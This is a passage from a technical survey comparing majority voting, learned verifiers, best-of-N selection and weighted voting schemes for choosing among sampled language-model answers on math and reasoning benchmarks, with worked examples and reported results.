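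Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model. With five samples, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score fell from 0.540 to 0.510. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891. Gemini 3 Flash became more accurate and slightly less faithful. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already right 98% of the time, and its faithfulness score rose from 0.440 to 0.541.

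Voting is unlikely to explain the Claude result. Each chain is drawn independently with the same prompt and settings, so drawing more of them can't change their average faithfulness. The jump from 0.270 to 0.891 is also far too large to be chance, so something else probably changed between the two conditions. An accuracy of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems, which suggests that some results were missing. The single-sample scores of 78% are also suspiciously low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since much smaller open models had scored above 80% on GSM8K by 2024. Cut-off responses or faulty answer extraction could explain both the low accuracy and the high faithfulness score, because a misread number will usually differ from the immediate answer.

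Voting could affect faithfulness only by selecting some chains over others, so a better test would compare the chains behind the winning answer with the rest. Mehta's measure can't compare the winning chains with one another, because they share a final answer and so get the same score. Mehta also describes a test that inserts a mistake into a chain and checks whether the answer changes. That test could score each chain separately.

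## Does a learned verifier choose better than a vote?

Unlike a vote, a verifier can use the reasoning in a response as well as its final answer, so it can pick a correct answer that only one sample reached. Whether it chooses better than a vote depends largely on how well its training suits the problems. On competition mathematics in 2023, a verifier trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps beat the vote by almost nine points. In a 2026 comparison on three reasoning models, verifiers built for general use mostly did worse than the vote.

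### How verifiers learn to score solutions

An outcome verifier estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one at OpenAI and introduced GSM8K in the same paper. They used three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems. This model is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if its final answer matches the key.
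3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

This produces about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. The generator was trained for only two passes through the problems, because more training made its solutions less varied and the verifier needs both right and wrong ones to learn from.

The verifier made a prediction after every token. A version that scored only the complete solution learned faster at first but ended up less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning and not just memorise the final answers.

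Labels based on final answers have an obvious weakness. If a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, like the unjustified subtraction in the 2x + 4 = 10 example, the verifier learns to give it a high score. A process verifier learns from a label for each step instead. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines its output as the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution:

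$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

In the egg problem, one faulty sample correctly added 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, then priced the eggs the woman had kept. A process verifier might give the addition 0.98 and the pricing 0.10. Multiplying these gives a score of 0.098, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The product also penalises length, since five steps at 0.98 each score 0.90 and twenty score 0.67.

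Having people label each step is expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several alternatives. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from each step several times and estimates the step's quality as the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. This only approximates checking the step, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a valid step. OmegaPRM uses tree search to collect such labels on a larger scale. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary text.

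### One set of samples, two results

Best-of-N selection returns the sample with the highest score. Suppose a model answers the egg problem five times and makes the same mistake in three of its answers. The last two columns show scores from two imaginary verifiers, which disagree only about sample 5.

| Sample | Answer | Mistake | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | Forgets the baking | 0.35 | 0.35 |
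| 2 | 26 | Forgets the baking | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 26 | Forgets the baking | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 18 | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 14 | Prices the eggs she kept | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The vote returns 26, which is wrong. Best-of-5 with verifier A returns the correct answer, 18, although only one sample reached it. With verifier B, best-of-5 returns 14, because one badly overrated solution is enough to win, even though B scored the other four samples as well as A did.

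A single strange response adds only one vote to an answer, so it rarely changes the result of a large vote. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so a single strange response can decide the result if the verifier scores it highest. The next section covers a compromise that uses the scores as vote weights.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

Cobbe and colleagues compared verification with fine-tuning because Wang and colleagues hadn't yet introduced self-consistency. With a verifier choosing among 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate on GSM8K than a fine-tuned 175B model giving a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe this gain as equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. However, if computation is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 solutions with a 6B model and reading each one with a 6B verifier takes about seven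 times as much computation as generating one answer with the 175B model.

The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised the correct answers before it learned what sound reasoning looks like. Pairing a large generator with a small verifier also worked much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly crude clues and didn't check the solutions thoroughly.

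A verifier that relies on crude clues can still help on familiar problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3B model on synthetic word problems with solutions written as Python programs, which brought it to 68.2% on GSM8K. Adding a verifier trained with GSM8K's own training questions raised this to 81.5%. The gain is large, but without a majority vote over the same samples for comparison, we can't tell how much of it required a verifier.

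Uesato and colleagues compared training with feedback on outcomes (final answers) and on individual reasoning steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K. Outcome feedback led to about as few wrong final answers as step feedback and needed less labelling, so the study gives little reason to collect step labels when only the final answer matters. Getting the reasoning right required step feedback or a learned substitute for it. Their best results cut final-answer errors from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

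Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used models built on GPT-4 and had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They concentrated the labelling on solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because best-of-N is most likely to choose these by mistake. They tested all the methods on 500 MATH problems, which others later used as MATH-500, with up to 1,860 samples per problem.

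| Method, with 1,860 samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Best-of-N, outcome verifier | 72.4% |
| Best-of-N, process verifier | 78.2% |

The process verifier chose the correct answer on 43 more problems than the vote did, while the outcome verifier did so on only about 14 more. The process verifier's lead over the outcome verifier widened with more samples.

The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process verifier replaced the human labellers and both kinds of verifier were trained on the same solutions. Step labels still gave better results. Their finding may differ from that of Uesato and colleagues because they used harder problems, a stronger model and many more step labels.

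The vote had a better chance against the learned verifier on problems from outside MATH. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each question from a set of recent American exams, including the Advanced Placement (AP) tests for school pupils.

| Exam | Vote | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
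| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The outcome verifier did worse than the vote on all three AP exams and clearly better only on the AMC, where the vote was weakest and the competition problems most resemble those in MATH. The process verifier beat the vote on every exam, but each exam had fewer than 100 questions, so its leads of four to nine points on the AP exams amount to only a few questions each.

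OpenAI's 2024 report on o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gives the best-known figures for a reasoning model. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one sample, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. The re-ranking used almost 16 times as many samples, but increasing a vote from 64 samples to 1,000 usually adds little, so the scoring function probably accounts for most of the ten-point difference. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the function or whether the function used vote counts.

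### Why best-of-N can get worse with more samples

Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 6B verifier rose with the number of solutions up to 400, then started to fall. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that gets a very high score. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar slight decline with their outcome verifier on the easiest MATH problems, where there was little left to gain from more samples, but not with their process verifier.

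A simple model shows how a fairly good verifier can produce this pattern. Suppose each sample is correct with probability 0.30, and the verifier ranks every correct solution above nearly all of the wrong ones. But 1 sample in 100 is a wrong solution that it rates above everything else. Best-of-N then succeeds when the pool contains at least one correct solution and no overrated one, which has probability

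$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

The first term is the chance that no sample is overrated. The second removes the cases in which there is no correct solution either.

| Samples | At least one correct | At least one overrated | Best-of-N is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 4.9% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
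| 400 | 100% | 98.2% | 1.8% |

Best-of-N, which keeps the sample the verifier scores highest, is most accurate at ten samples. By then the model has almost certainly produced a correct solution, so further samples mainly add chances of a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly. With 400 samples, best-of-N does far worse than a single sample, even though the verifier is wrong about only 1% of the model's solutions.

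As samples are added, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, while best-of-N approaches the answer in whichever possible response the verifier scores highest, which may be extremely rare.

Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues analysed the worst case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, derive the same bound as a special case of their own. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and let ε² be the average squared error of the verifier's scores on the model's own samples. Leaving out constant factors, the quality of the response that best-of-N selects can fall short of the best possible by as much as

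$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The square root comes from the way a verifier can concentrate its errors. Imagine a group of poor responses with a total probability of 1/N. The verifier overrates each of them by √(Nε²) and scores everything else perfectly. Its average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N} \times N\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$$

so by this measure it is as accurate as before. But a pool of N samples has about a 63% chance of containing a member of the group, and best-of-N may then choose it. With ε² = 0.0001, such a group can lower the quality of the chosen response by 0.1 when N is 100, and by 0.5 when N is 2,500.

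Taking too few samples is also a mistake, because a correct response with probability p takes about 1/p samples to appear. In the worst case, the best number of samples is therefore about 1/p, but p is unknown in practice. This worst case can occur when the verifier's errors follow an unlucky pattern. If a verifier rarely gives top scores to wrong responses, its choices may keep improving as the number of samples grows into the thousands.

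Majority voting does worst when the most common answer is wrong. Di and colleagues designed Best-of-Majority to limit both this risk and that of best-of-N. It discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then picks the highest-scoring answer among the rest. This removes the rare answers that cause best-of-N to decline. Its worst-case shortfall depends on √(ε²/p), which doesn't grow with N. If p is 0.05 and ε² is 0.0001, this is about 0.045, whereas best-of-N's √(Nε²) reaches about 0.45 with 2,000 samples.

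A test of Best-of-Majority used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and AceMath-7B-RM, a verifier trained on mathematics. With 500 samples per problem on MATH-500, choosing by the verifier's score alone was right 83.6% of the time and the vote 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Its best result is only five problems better than the vote, and the threshold was chosen using the test problems themselves. On AIME problems, the accuracy of choosing by score tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while the vote's accuracy stayed low throughout.

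Di and colleagues used a slight variation on the usual best-of-N, averaging the scores of all samples that shared an answer before choosing an answer. Averaging reduces the effect of a single overrated sample when many others share its answer, but not when the answer occurs only once.

### Verifiers for current reasoning models

Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the same five responses from reasoning models. Three of the methods used reward models (here, outcome verifiers) that ranked first, sixth and ninth on a public leaderboard in September 2025. In another, the reasoning model itself read the end of all five responses and chose one. Each row of the table shows whichever reward model did best, which slightly overstates their accuracy in practice because nobody would know in advance which one to use. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect choice, which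 equals coverage with five samples.

| Model | Test | Random choice | Vote | Best reward model | Model as judge | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 88.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 67.7% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 93.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
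| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2024 | 73.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025 | 64.0% | 76.7% | 70.6% | 72.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2025 | 86.0% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 92.7% |

The vote beat the best reward model in seven of the eight rows. Several differences are small enough to be chance, but the five-point and six-point gaps on AIME 2025 are larger than the reported uncertainty. For gpt-oss-20b on that test, the vote achieved 62% of the improvement a perfect choice would have brought, and the best reward model achieved 25%. The reward models probably lost because they weren't very good at telling right solutions from wrong ones on hard problems. Rare overrated responses are a less likely cause, because they have little chance of appearing among only five samples.

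This result may not apply to process verifiers trained specifically for competition mathematics, which the comparison didn't include. But such verifiers have also had trouble with unfamiliar problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that process verifiers typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On those harder problems, they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

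The judge beat the best reward model on AIME 2025 for two of the three models, but usually did worse than majority voting. A pairwise tournament judged by gpt-oss-20b scored 82.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 85.4% for the vote. More checking may help, since *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that repeated sampling and self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance above o1-Preview's on popular benchmarks.

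### Counting the cost of checking

Comparisons with equal numbers of samples favour verifiers, because counting votes costs almost nothing and scoring solutions doesn't. Let one solution cost one unit, let one check cost c units, and suppose the verifier checks each of N solutions V times. The total is

$$N(1 + cV)$$

A verifier that only outputs a score still has to process every token of the solution. If it is as large as the generator, scoring a solution takes roughly as much computation as generating it (c ≈ 1), so best-of-32 takes about as much computation as a vote over 64. Best-of-32 may take less time than this suggests, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one. A smaller verifier needs less computation, and a 70B verifier scoring the output of a 20B model needs much more.

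Generative verifiers write out a chain of thought before they judge a solution. Averaging the verdicts from several checks makes the score more reliable but quickly uses up the compute budget. If each check is as long as the solution and the verifier makes eight checks per solution, the compute needed to sample 72 solutions for a vote is enough to generate and check only eight.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi et al., 2025) compares voting with a generative verifier at equal computation. Voting did better at most practical budgets, across several models and tests. The verifier needed up to eight times as much computation to match the vote, and considerably more to beat it clearly. A verifier that beats voting on the same number of samples can therefore still do worse when both methods use the same amount of computation. Singhi and colleagues also found that as the budget grows, the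 number of solutions should increase faster than the number of checks per solution.

Some useful verifiers need little extra computation. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking program on five features of each candidate answer. One feature is the answer's number of votes relative to the leading answer, and others measure how similar the answers and the chains of thought are to one another. The only extra neural network is a text-comparison model with 22.7 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the Llama model that writes the answers.

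On PopQA, a test of factual questions, often about obscure subjects, this ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than the vote was with 99. With the same number of samples, it was ahead by roughly four to six points. Votes on such questions can be very close. When the researchers asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, 47 of 99 samples said Stephen King and 42 correctly said Dean Koontz, so even weak additional evidence could change the result. On MATH-500, the ranker was only about as accurate as other methods. Unlike a plain vote, it also needs training questions with known answers.

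### When each method does better

Komiyama and colleagues recorded 85 answers from gpt-oss-20b to each AIME 2025 problem. These answers show where a verifier could help. The most common answer was correct on 27 of the 30 problems. The table lists the three exceptions and problem 13, which had the lowest success rate among those 27.

| Problem | Correct samples | Correct answer | Most common answer |
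|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 17 of 85 | 204 | 204 |
| 30 | 14 of 85 | 240 | 188 |
| 14 | 3 of 85 | 60 | 74 |
| 15 | 0 of 85 | 735 | 147 |

On problem 13, only one sample in five was right, but the wrong answers were split widely enough that the right one won the vote. A verifier could not improve on that result and might choose a wrong answer instead. Problem 30 had nearly the same success rate, but one wrong answer was more common than the right one, so a vote over many samples fails where a verifier could still choose correctly. Neither method is likely to solve problem 15, because the model never produced the right answer in 85 attempts.

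Problem 14 shows how accurate a verifier has to be when correct answers are rare. At the observed success rate, about 64 samples are needed for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. The verifier then has to score a correct solution above about 62 wrong ones. If it badly overrates just 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that it overrates none of the 62 is only 54%. On problem 30, 13 samples are enough for the same 90% chance, and the same verifier has about a 90% chance of overrating none of the 11 or so wrong solutions.

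When compute is limited and no verifier has been trained on similar problems, the vote is usually the safer choice. Best-of-N becomes more attractive when the model often produces the right answer but not as its most common answer, when a verifier has been accurate on similar questions, and when there is enough compute to both generate and check the samples. A verifier that does well with ten samples may not do well with a thousand, so it helps to measure its accuracy at the number of samples it will be used on before relying on it.

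Where an exact rule exists, it is better than a learned score. On problem 22 of the same contest, Phi-4-reasoning gave the correct answer, 237, in 45 of 160 samples, but its most common answer was 60671. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a one-line program could have discarded the votes for 60671. Another wrong answer might still have won, but only with more than 45 votes.

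## Do weighted votes beat a plain count?

Weighted votes can beat a plain count, but usually by little, because the weights seldom differ enough to change the winner. A weighted vote gives the i-th sample a weight wᵢ of zero or more and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

A plain count is a weighted vote with equal weights. Doubling every weight does not change which answer wins, so only the relative weights of samples for the same question matter.

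Suppose a model answers the egg problem six times, and a verifier scores each solution.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 18 (correct) | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The plain vote returns 26. Best-of-N returns 14, because the verifier overrates one wrong solution. The weighted vote returns 18.

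For the weights to change the result, they have to outweigh the lead in votes. If the leader has n₁ votes with an average weight of w̄₁, and a rival has n₂ votes with an average weight of w̄₂, the rival overtakes it when

$$\frac{\bar{w}_2}{\bar{w}_1} > \frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

In the example, the ratio of weights is 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and anything above 3/2 is enough for 18 to win. In a 7–1 vote, the rival would win only if its weight were more than seven times the leader's average.

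With many samples, the weighted vote picks the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. It can therefore be right when the most probable answer is wrong, which a large plain vote can't.

### The model's own probabilities

The cheapest weight is the probability the model gave to the response, which it calculates anyway while writing. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried this product as a weight, and also a length-normalised version, the geometric mean of the K token probabilities:

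$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k)\right)$$

These are their results with PaLM-540B.

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% | 94.7% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Plain vote | 74.4% | 99.3% | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| Weighted, normalised | 74.1% | 99.3% | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| Weighted, unnormalised | 59.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

Normalised weights made almost no difference, while unnormalised weights did worse than greedy decoding on three of the four tests.

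The unnormalised weights fail because they are so unequal that a few short or fluent chains decide the vote. If every token has a probability of 0.90, a chain of 50 tokens gets 194 times the weight of a chain of 100. Even when two chains both have 100 tokens, one with an average token probability of 0.92 gets nine times the weight of one with 0.90.

These weights also count the same information twice, because a plain vote already favours likely chains. With enough samples, they have the same effect as power sampling with α = 2, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in the earlier example.

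Normalisation causes the opposite problem. The same two chains now have weights of 0.92 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.02. With 40 samples, the closest result short of a tie is 20–19, and overturning it requires a weight ratio above 1.05. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised probabilities were very close together, and concluded that the model couldn't distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions.

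"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tested dividing each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which removes the effect of the count. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%, because an answer with one vote at 0.92 then beats an answer with 30 votes averaging 0.90. Nearly all of the useful information was therefore in the count.

Picking the single most likely sample also ignores how many samples reach each answer. When Wang and colleagues tried this with code-davinci-001, accuracy rose as they drew more samples, but much less than with a vote.

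Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, tried to combine the two sources of information. They treat an answer's vote share as an estimate of whether it is right, with a target of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the answer with probability p, the average squared error after n samples is

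$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \big(p - \mathbb{1}(\text{correct})\big)^2$$

The first term is the error from taking a limited number of samples. The second comes from the model itself, and more samples can't reduce it.

To shrink the first term faster, Zhou and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the distinct chains that reach each answer. Once a chain has appeared, its probability is known exactly, so the only error comes from chains that haven't appeared yet. Suppose four chains, each with probability 0.10, lead to the same answer. After 50 samples, each has only a 0.5% chance of being missing, so the estimate is nearly exact, while the vote share would typically be off by about 0.07.

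Real chains are much less likely than this. A chain of 100 tokens with an average token probability of 0.90 has a total probability of about 0.00003, so 64 samples cover almost none of the possible chains. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears when probabilities are this low. If no chain appears twice, their formula is the same as the unnormalised weighted vote that did badly with PaLM-540B. Their results with it were much better, perhaps because they used different models or handled length differently.

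The full method, RPC, first discards unlikely chains. For each question, it fits two overlapping distributions to the chains' probabilities, one for a high-probability group and one for a low-probability group. It drops chains that are more likely to belong to the low group, unless their probability is above the overall average. The table compares RPC with a plain vote and with ranking single chains by probability. The results are for InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, with 64 samples on MATH and 128 on the other tests.

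| Test | Likeliest chain | Plain vote | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.99% | 50.57% | 51.95% |
| MathOdyssey | 27.35% | 28.25% | 31.62% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.27% | 11.07% | 11.14% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 5.96% | 9.40% | 9.74% |

RPC was on average 1.29 points more accurate than the plain vote, with most of the gain coming from MathOdyssey. It also matched the plain vote's best accuracy with 50% to 71% fewer samples. Without the pruning step, adding up probabilities saved no samples on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench, so much of the saving came from pruning. With another model, DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the average gain in accuracy over the same four tests was only 0.18 points.

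### Verifier scores

A verifier's scores can differ much more between right and wrong solutions than the model's own probabilities do, so they can be more useful as vote weights. DiVeRSe, which Li, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early method that weighted votes by a verifier's scores. It scored 83.2% on GSM8K with code-davinci-002, about five points above the 78.0% that Wang and colleagues got from a plain vote with the same model. That gain reflects both the verifier and DiVeRSe's other change, varying the examples in the prompt. The previous best published score, 74.4%, came from a plain vote with a different model, PaLM-540B.

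*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared plain and weighted voting with best-of-N, greedy search and two kinds of tree search. According to Di and colleagues, it found that weighting votes by a verifier's scores was more accurate than a plain vote, though this requires running the verifier.

A weighted vote can fail no matter how many samples are drawn, even when the verifier scores every correct solution above every wrong one. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.20 and its solutions score 0.9. One wrong answer has probability 0.50 and its solutions score 0.5, and the other wrong answers are rare. Each sample adds an average of 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the correct answer's total and 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the wrong answer's, so the wrong answer wins any large weighted vote. Best-of-N picks the single highest-scoring solution, so it answers correctly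 if the pool contains at least one correct solution.

Squaring the scores would fix this example, since the averages become 0.162 and 0.125. But Di and colleagues proved that every fixed, increasing weighting function w has cases where it fails, no matter how many samples the model draws and even if the scores are exact. Such a case exists whenever the correct answer's probability p is low enough that

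$$\frac{1}{p} \ge 1 + \frac{2\,w(1)}{w(1/2)}$$

The condition is p ≤ 1/5 when the weights are the scores themselves, p ≤ 1/9 when they are the squared scores, and p ≤ 1/17 when they are the cubed scores. Steeper weights therefore make these failures rarer, but also bring the method closer to best-of-N, where one overrated solution can decide the result.

The theorem is less of a concern for mathematics because its difficult case depends on popular answers that deserve half credit. If every answer is either right or wrong, an exact verifier gives each wrong answer zero, and a weighted vote that ignores zeros picks the correct answer as soon as it appears. But real verifiers give wrong solutions middling scores, so a vote weighted by those scores can fail as in the example.

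As a remedy, Di and colleagues propose Best-of-Majority, described in the previous section, which scores only the answers whose vote share reaches a threshold. In theory, this threshold should be three-quarters of the correct answer's probability. That is 15% in the example, so both leading answers usually pass in a large sample, and the correct one wins with a score of 0.9 against 0.5.

Nobody knows the correct answer's probability in advance, so in practice the threshold is a guess. A threshold that is too low lets in the rare, overrated answers that cause best-of-N to fail, while one that is too high removes the right answer. The MATH-500 test used thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5%, so an answer needed only two to eight of the 500 samples. In their main experiments, Di and colleagues compared Best-of-Majority with plain voting and best-of-N but not with a weighted vote, so its advantage over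 weighted voting remains theoretical.

### Confidence and regenerated answers

Other methods get more informative weights from the model without training a verifier. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had models rate their own chains. The best rating was the probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. Their weighted vote, CISC, needed over 40% fewer samples on average than a plain vote.

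They also found that the usual measures of a good confidence score can mislead here. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* recounts that the best-calibrated score gave the smallest improvement. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 in every sample for an easy question and 0.4 in every sample for a hard one. The score separates right answers from wrong ones across the whole test, but it can't change the outcome of any vote, because all the samples for a question have the same weight. Weighting helps when right samples score higher than wrong ones for the same question.

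*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which measures how certain the model was about its next tokens in particular stretches of the chain, such as the end. A short passage of faulty reasoning may barely change an average over thousands of tokens. DeepConf discards the least confident chains, then takes a weighted vote over the rest. With 512 samples from gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, it scored 99.9%, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote.

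That gain averages less than one problem on a 30-problem contest. The setup can make a bigger difference than the voting method. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, a plain vote with the same model levelled off at 90.0% on the same contest.

Prefix consistency, which that paper introduced in May 2026, tests each chain instead of using its probabilities. It cuts the chain off after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the ending again, and checks whether the answer is the same. If it is, the answer gets a weight of 1. If not, the old and new answers each get a smaller weight (1/8 in the version that did best on the hardest problems), so an answer that appears only in a rewritten ending can also win.

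The method depends on right answers recurring more often than wrong ones. They did in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four tests. The table shows the rates for gpt-oss-120b, averaged over questions with both right and wrong samples. BRUMO is another mathematics contest.

| Test | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
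| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 25% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% | 35% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 39% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% | 40% |

The last column applies the paper's theorem for questions with only two possible answers. Let p be the model's success rate on a question, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. If the two endings of a chain disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so the chain favours neither. Only repeated answers count, and the correct one wins a large vote when p × r_C is greater than (1 − p) × r_W, that is, when

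$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

A plain vote needs p to be above 50%. With the FrontierScience rates, prefix consistency could succeed with anything above about 25%.

The rates in the table are averages across questions. Right answers came back less often on harder questions, while the rate for wrong answers changed little. The gap between the two rates, which the method relies on, is therefore smallest on the questions where a plain vote most needs correcting. Right answers still came back more often than wrong ones on questions with success rates below 50%.

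Prefix consistency separated right samples from wrong ones for the same question better than the competing confidence scores did in 15 of the 20 combinations. DeepConf's end-of-chain score did slightly better for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, with an AUROC of 0.703 against 0.669. But for Ministral3-14B its AUROC was between 0.349 and 0.421 on all four tests, so wrong chains tended to get higher confidence scores than right ones.

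The paper's main result is that prefix consistency saves tokens. It reached 99% of the improvement that a plain vote eventually brings with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and 21 times fewer at best, including those for the new endings. The choice of 99% makes the saving look large. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a plain vote with gpt-oss-120b got 90% of its 16-point improvement with 107,000 tokens but needed 2.5 million to reach 99%, so most of the tokens saved would have gone towards the last point and a half of accuracy. Where a plain vote already worked well, as with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, prefix consistency used more tokens.

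### A test of 280 combinations

In September 2026, Althoubi tested seven weighted votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations in total. Six votes each took their weights from a single signal, such as token probability, response length or the number of hedging words like "maybe". The seventh used a score fitted to all six signals. None of the 280 beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

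The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of the 65,576 comparisons. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if it had been right every time, accuracy would have risen by only 1.5 points. If the plain vote was right in the other 43.7% of these cases, the actual gain was about 0.2 points.

This is strong evidence that such weights seldom matter with eight samples, but it only weakly supports the claim that they never help. The weighted and plain votes differed on an average of 3.6 questions per combination. To be statistically significant after correction for 280 tests, a weighted vote would have to differ from the plain count on at least 13 questions and be right on all of them. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative for this reason. The 56.3% may reflect a small real benefit, although the seven votes used the same samples, so their results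 aren't independent.

The null result is compatible with DeepConf's because the two experiments tested different things. Althoubi only reweighted samples and notes that the study doesn't cover methods that discard low-confidence ones. Discarding a sample sets its weight to zero, which can change the winning answer when modest differences in weight can't. It also requires a large pool. Keeping the most confident tenth of 512 samples leaves about 51 votes, but keeping a tenth of eight leaves at most one, which is the same as picking the most confident sample.

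Even if no samples are discarded, weights have little chance of changing the winner when there are only eight samples. The closest result short of a tie is 4–3, and to overturn it, the rival's average weight must be more than a third higher than the leader's. With 64 samples, the closest result is 32–31, and the rival's average weight needs to be only just over 3% higher. More samples also give a steadier estimate of each answer's average weight.

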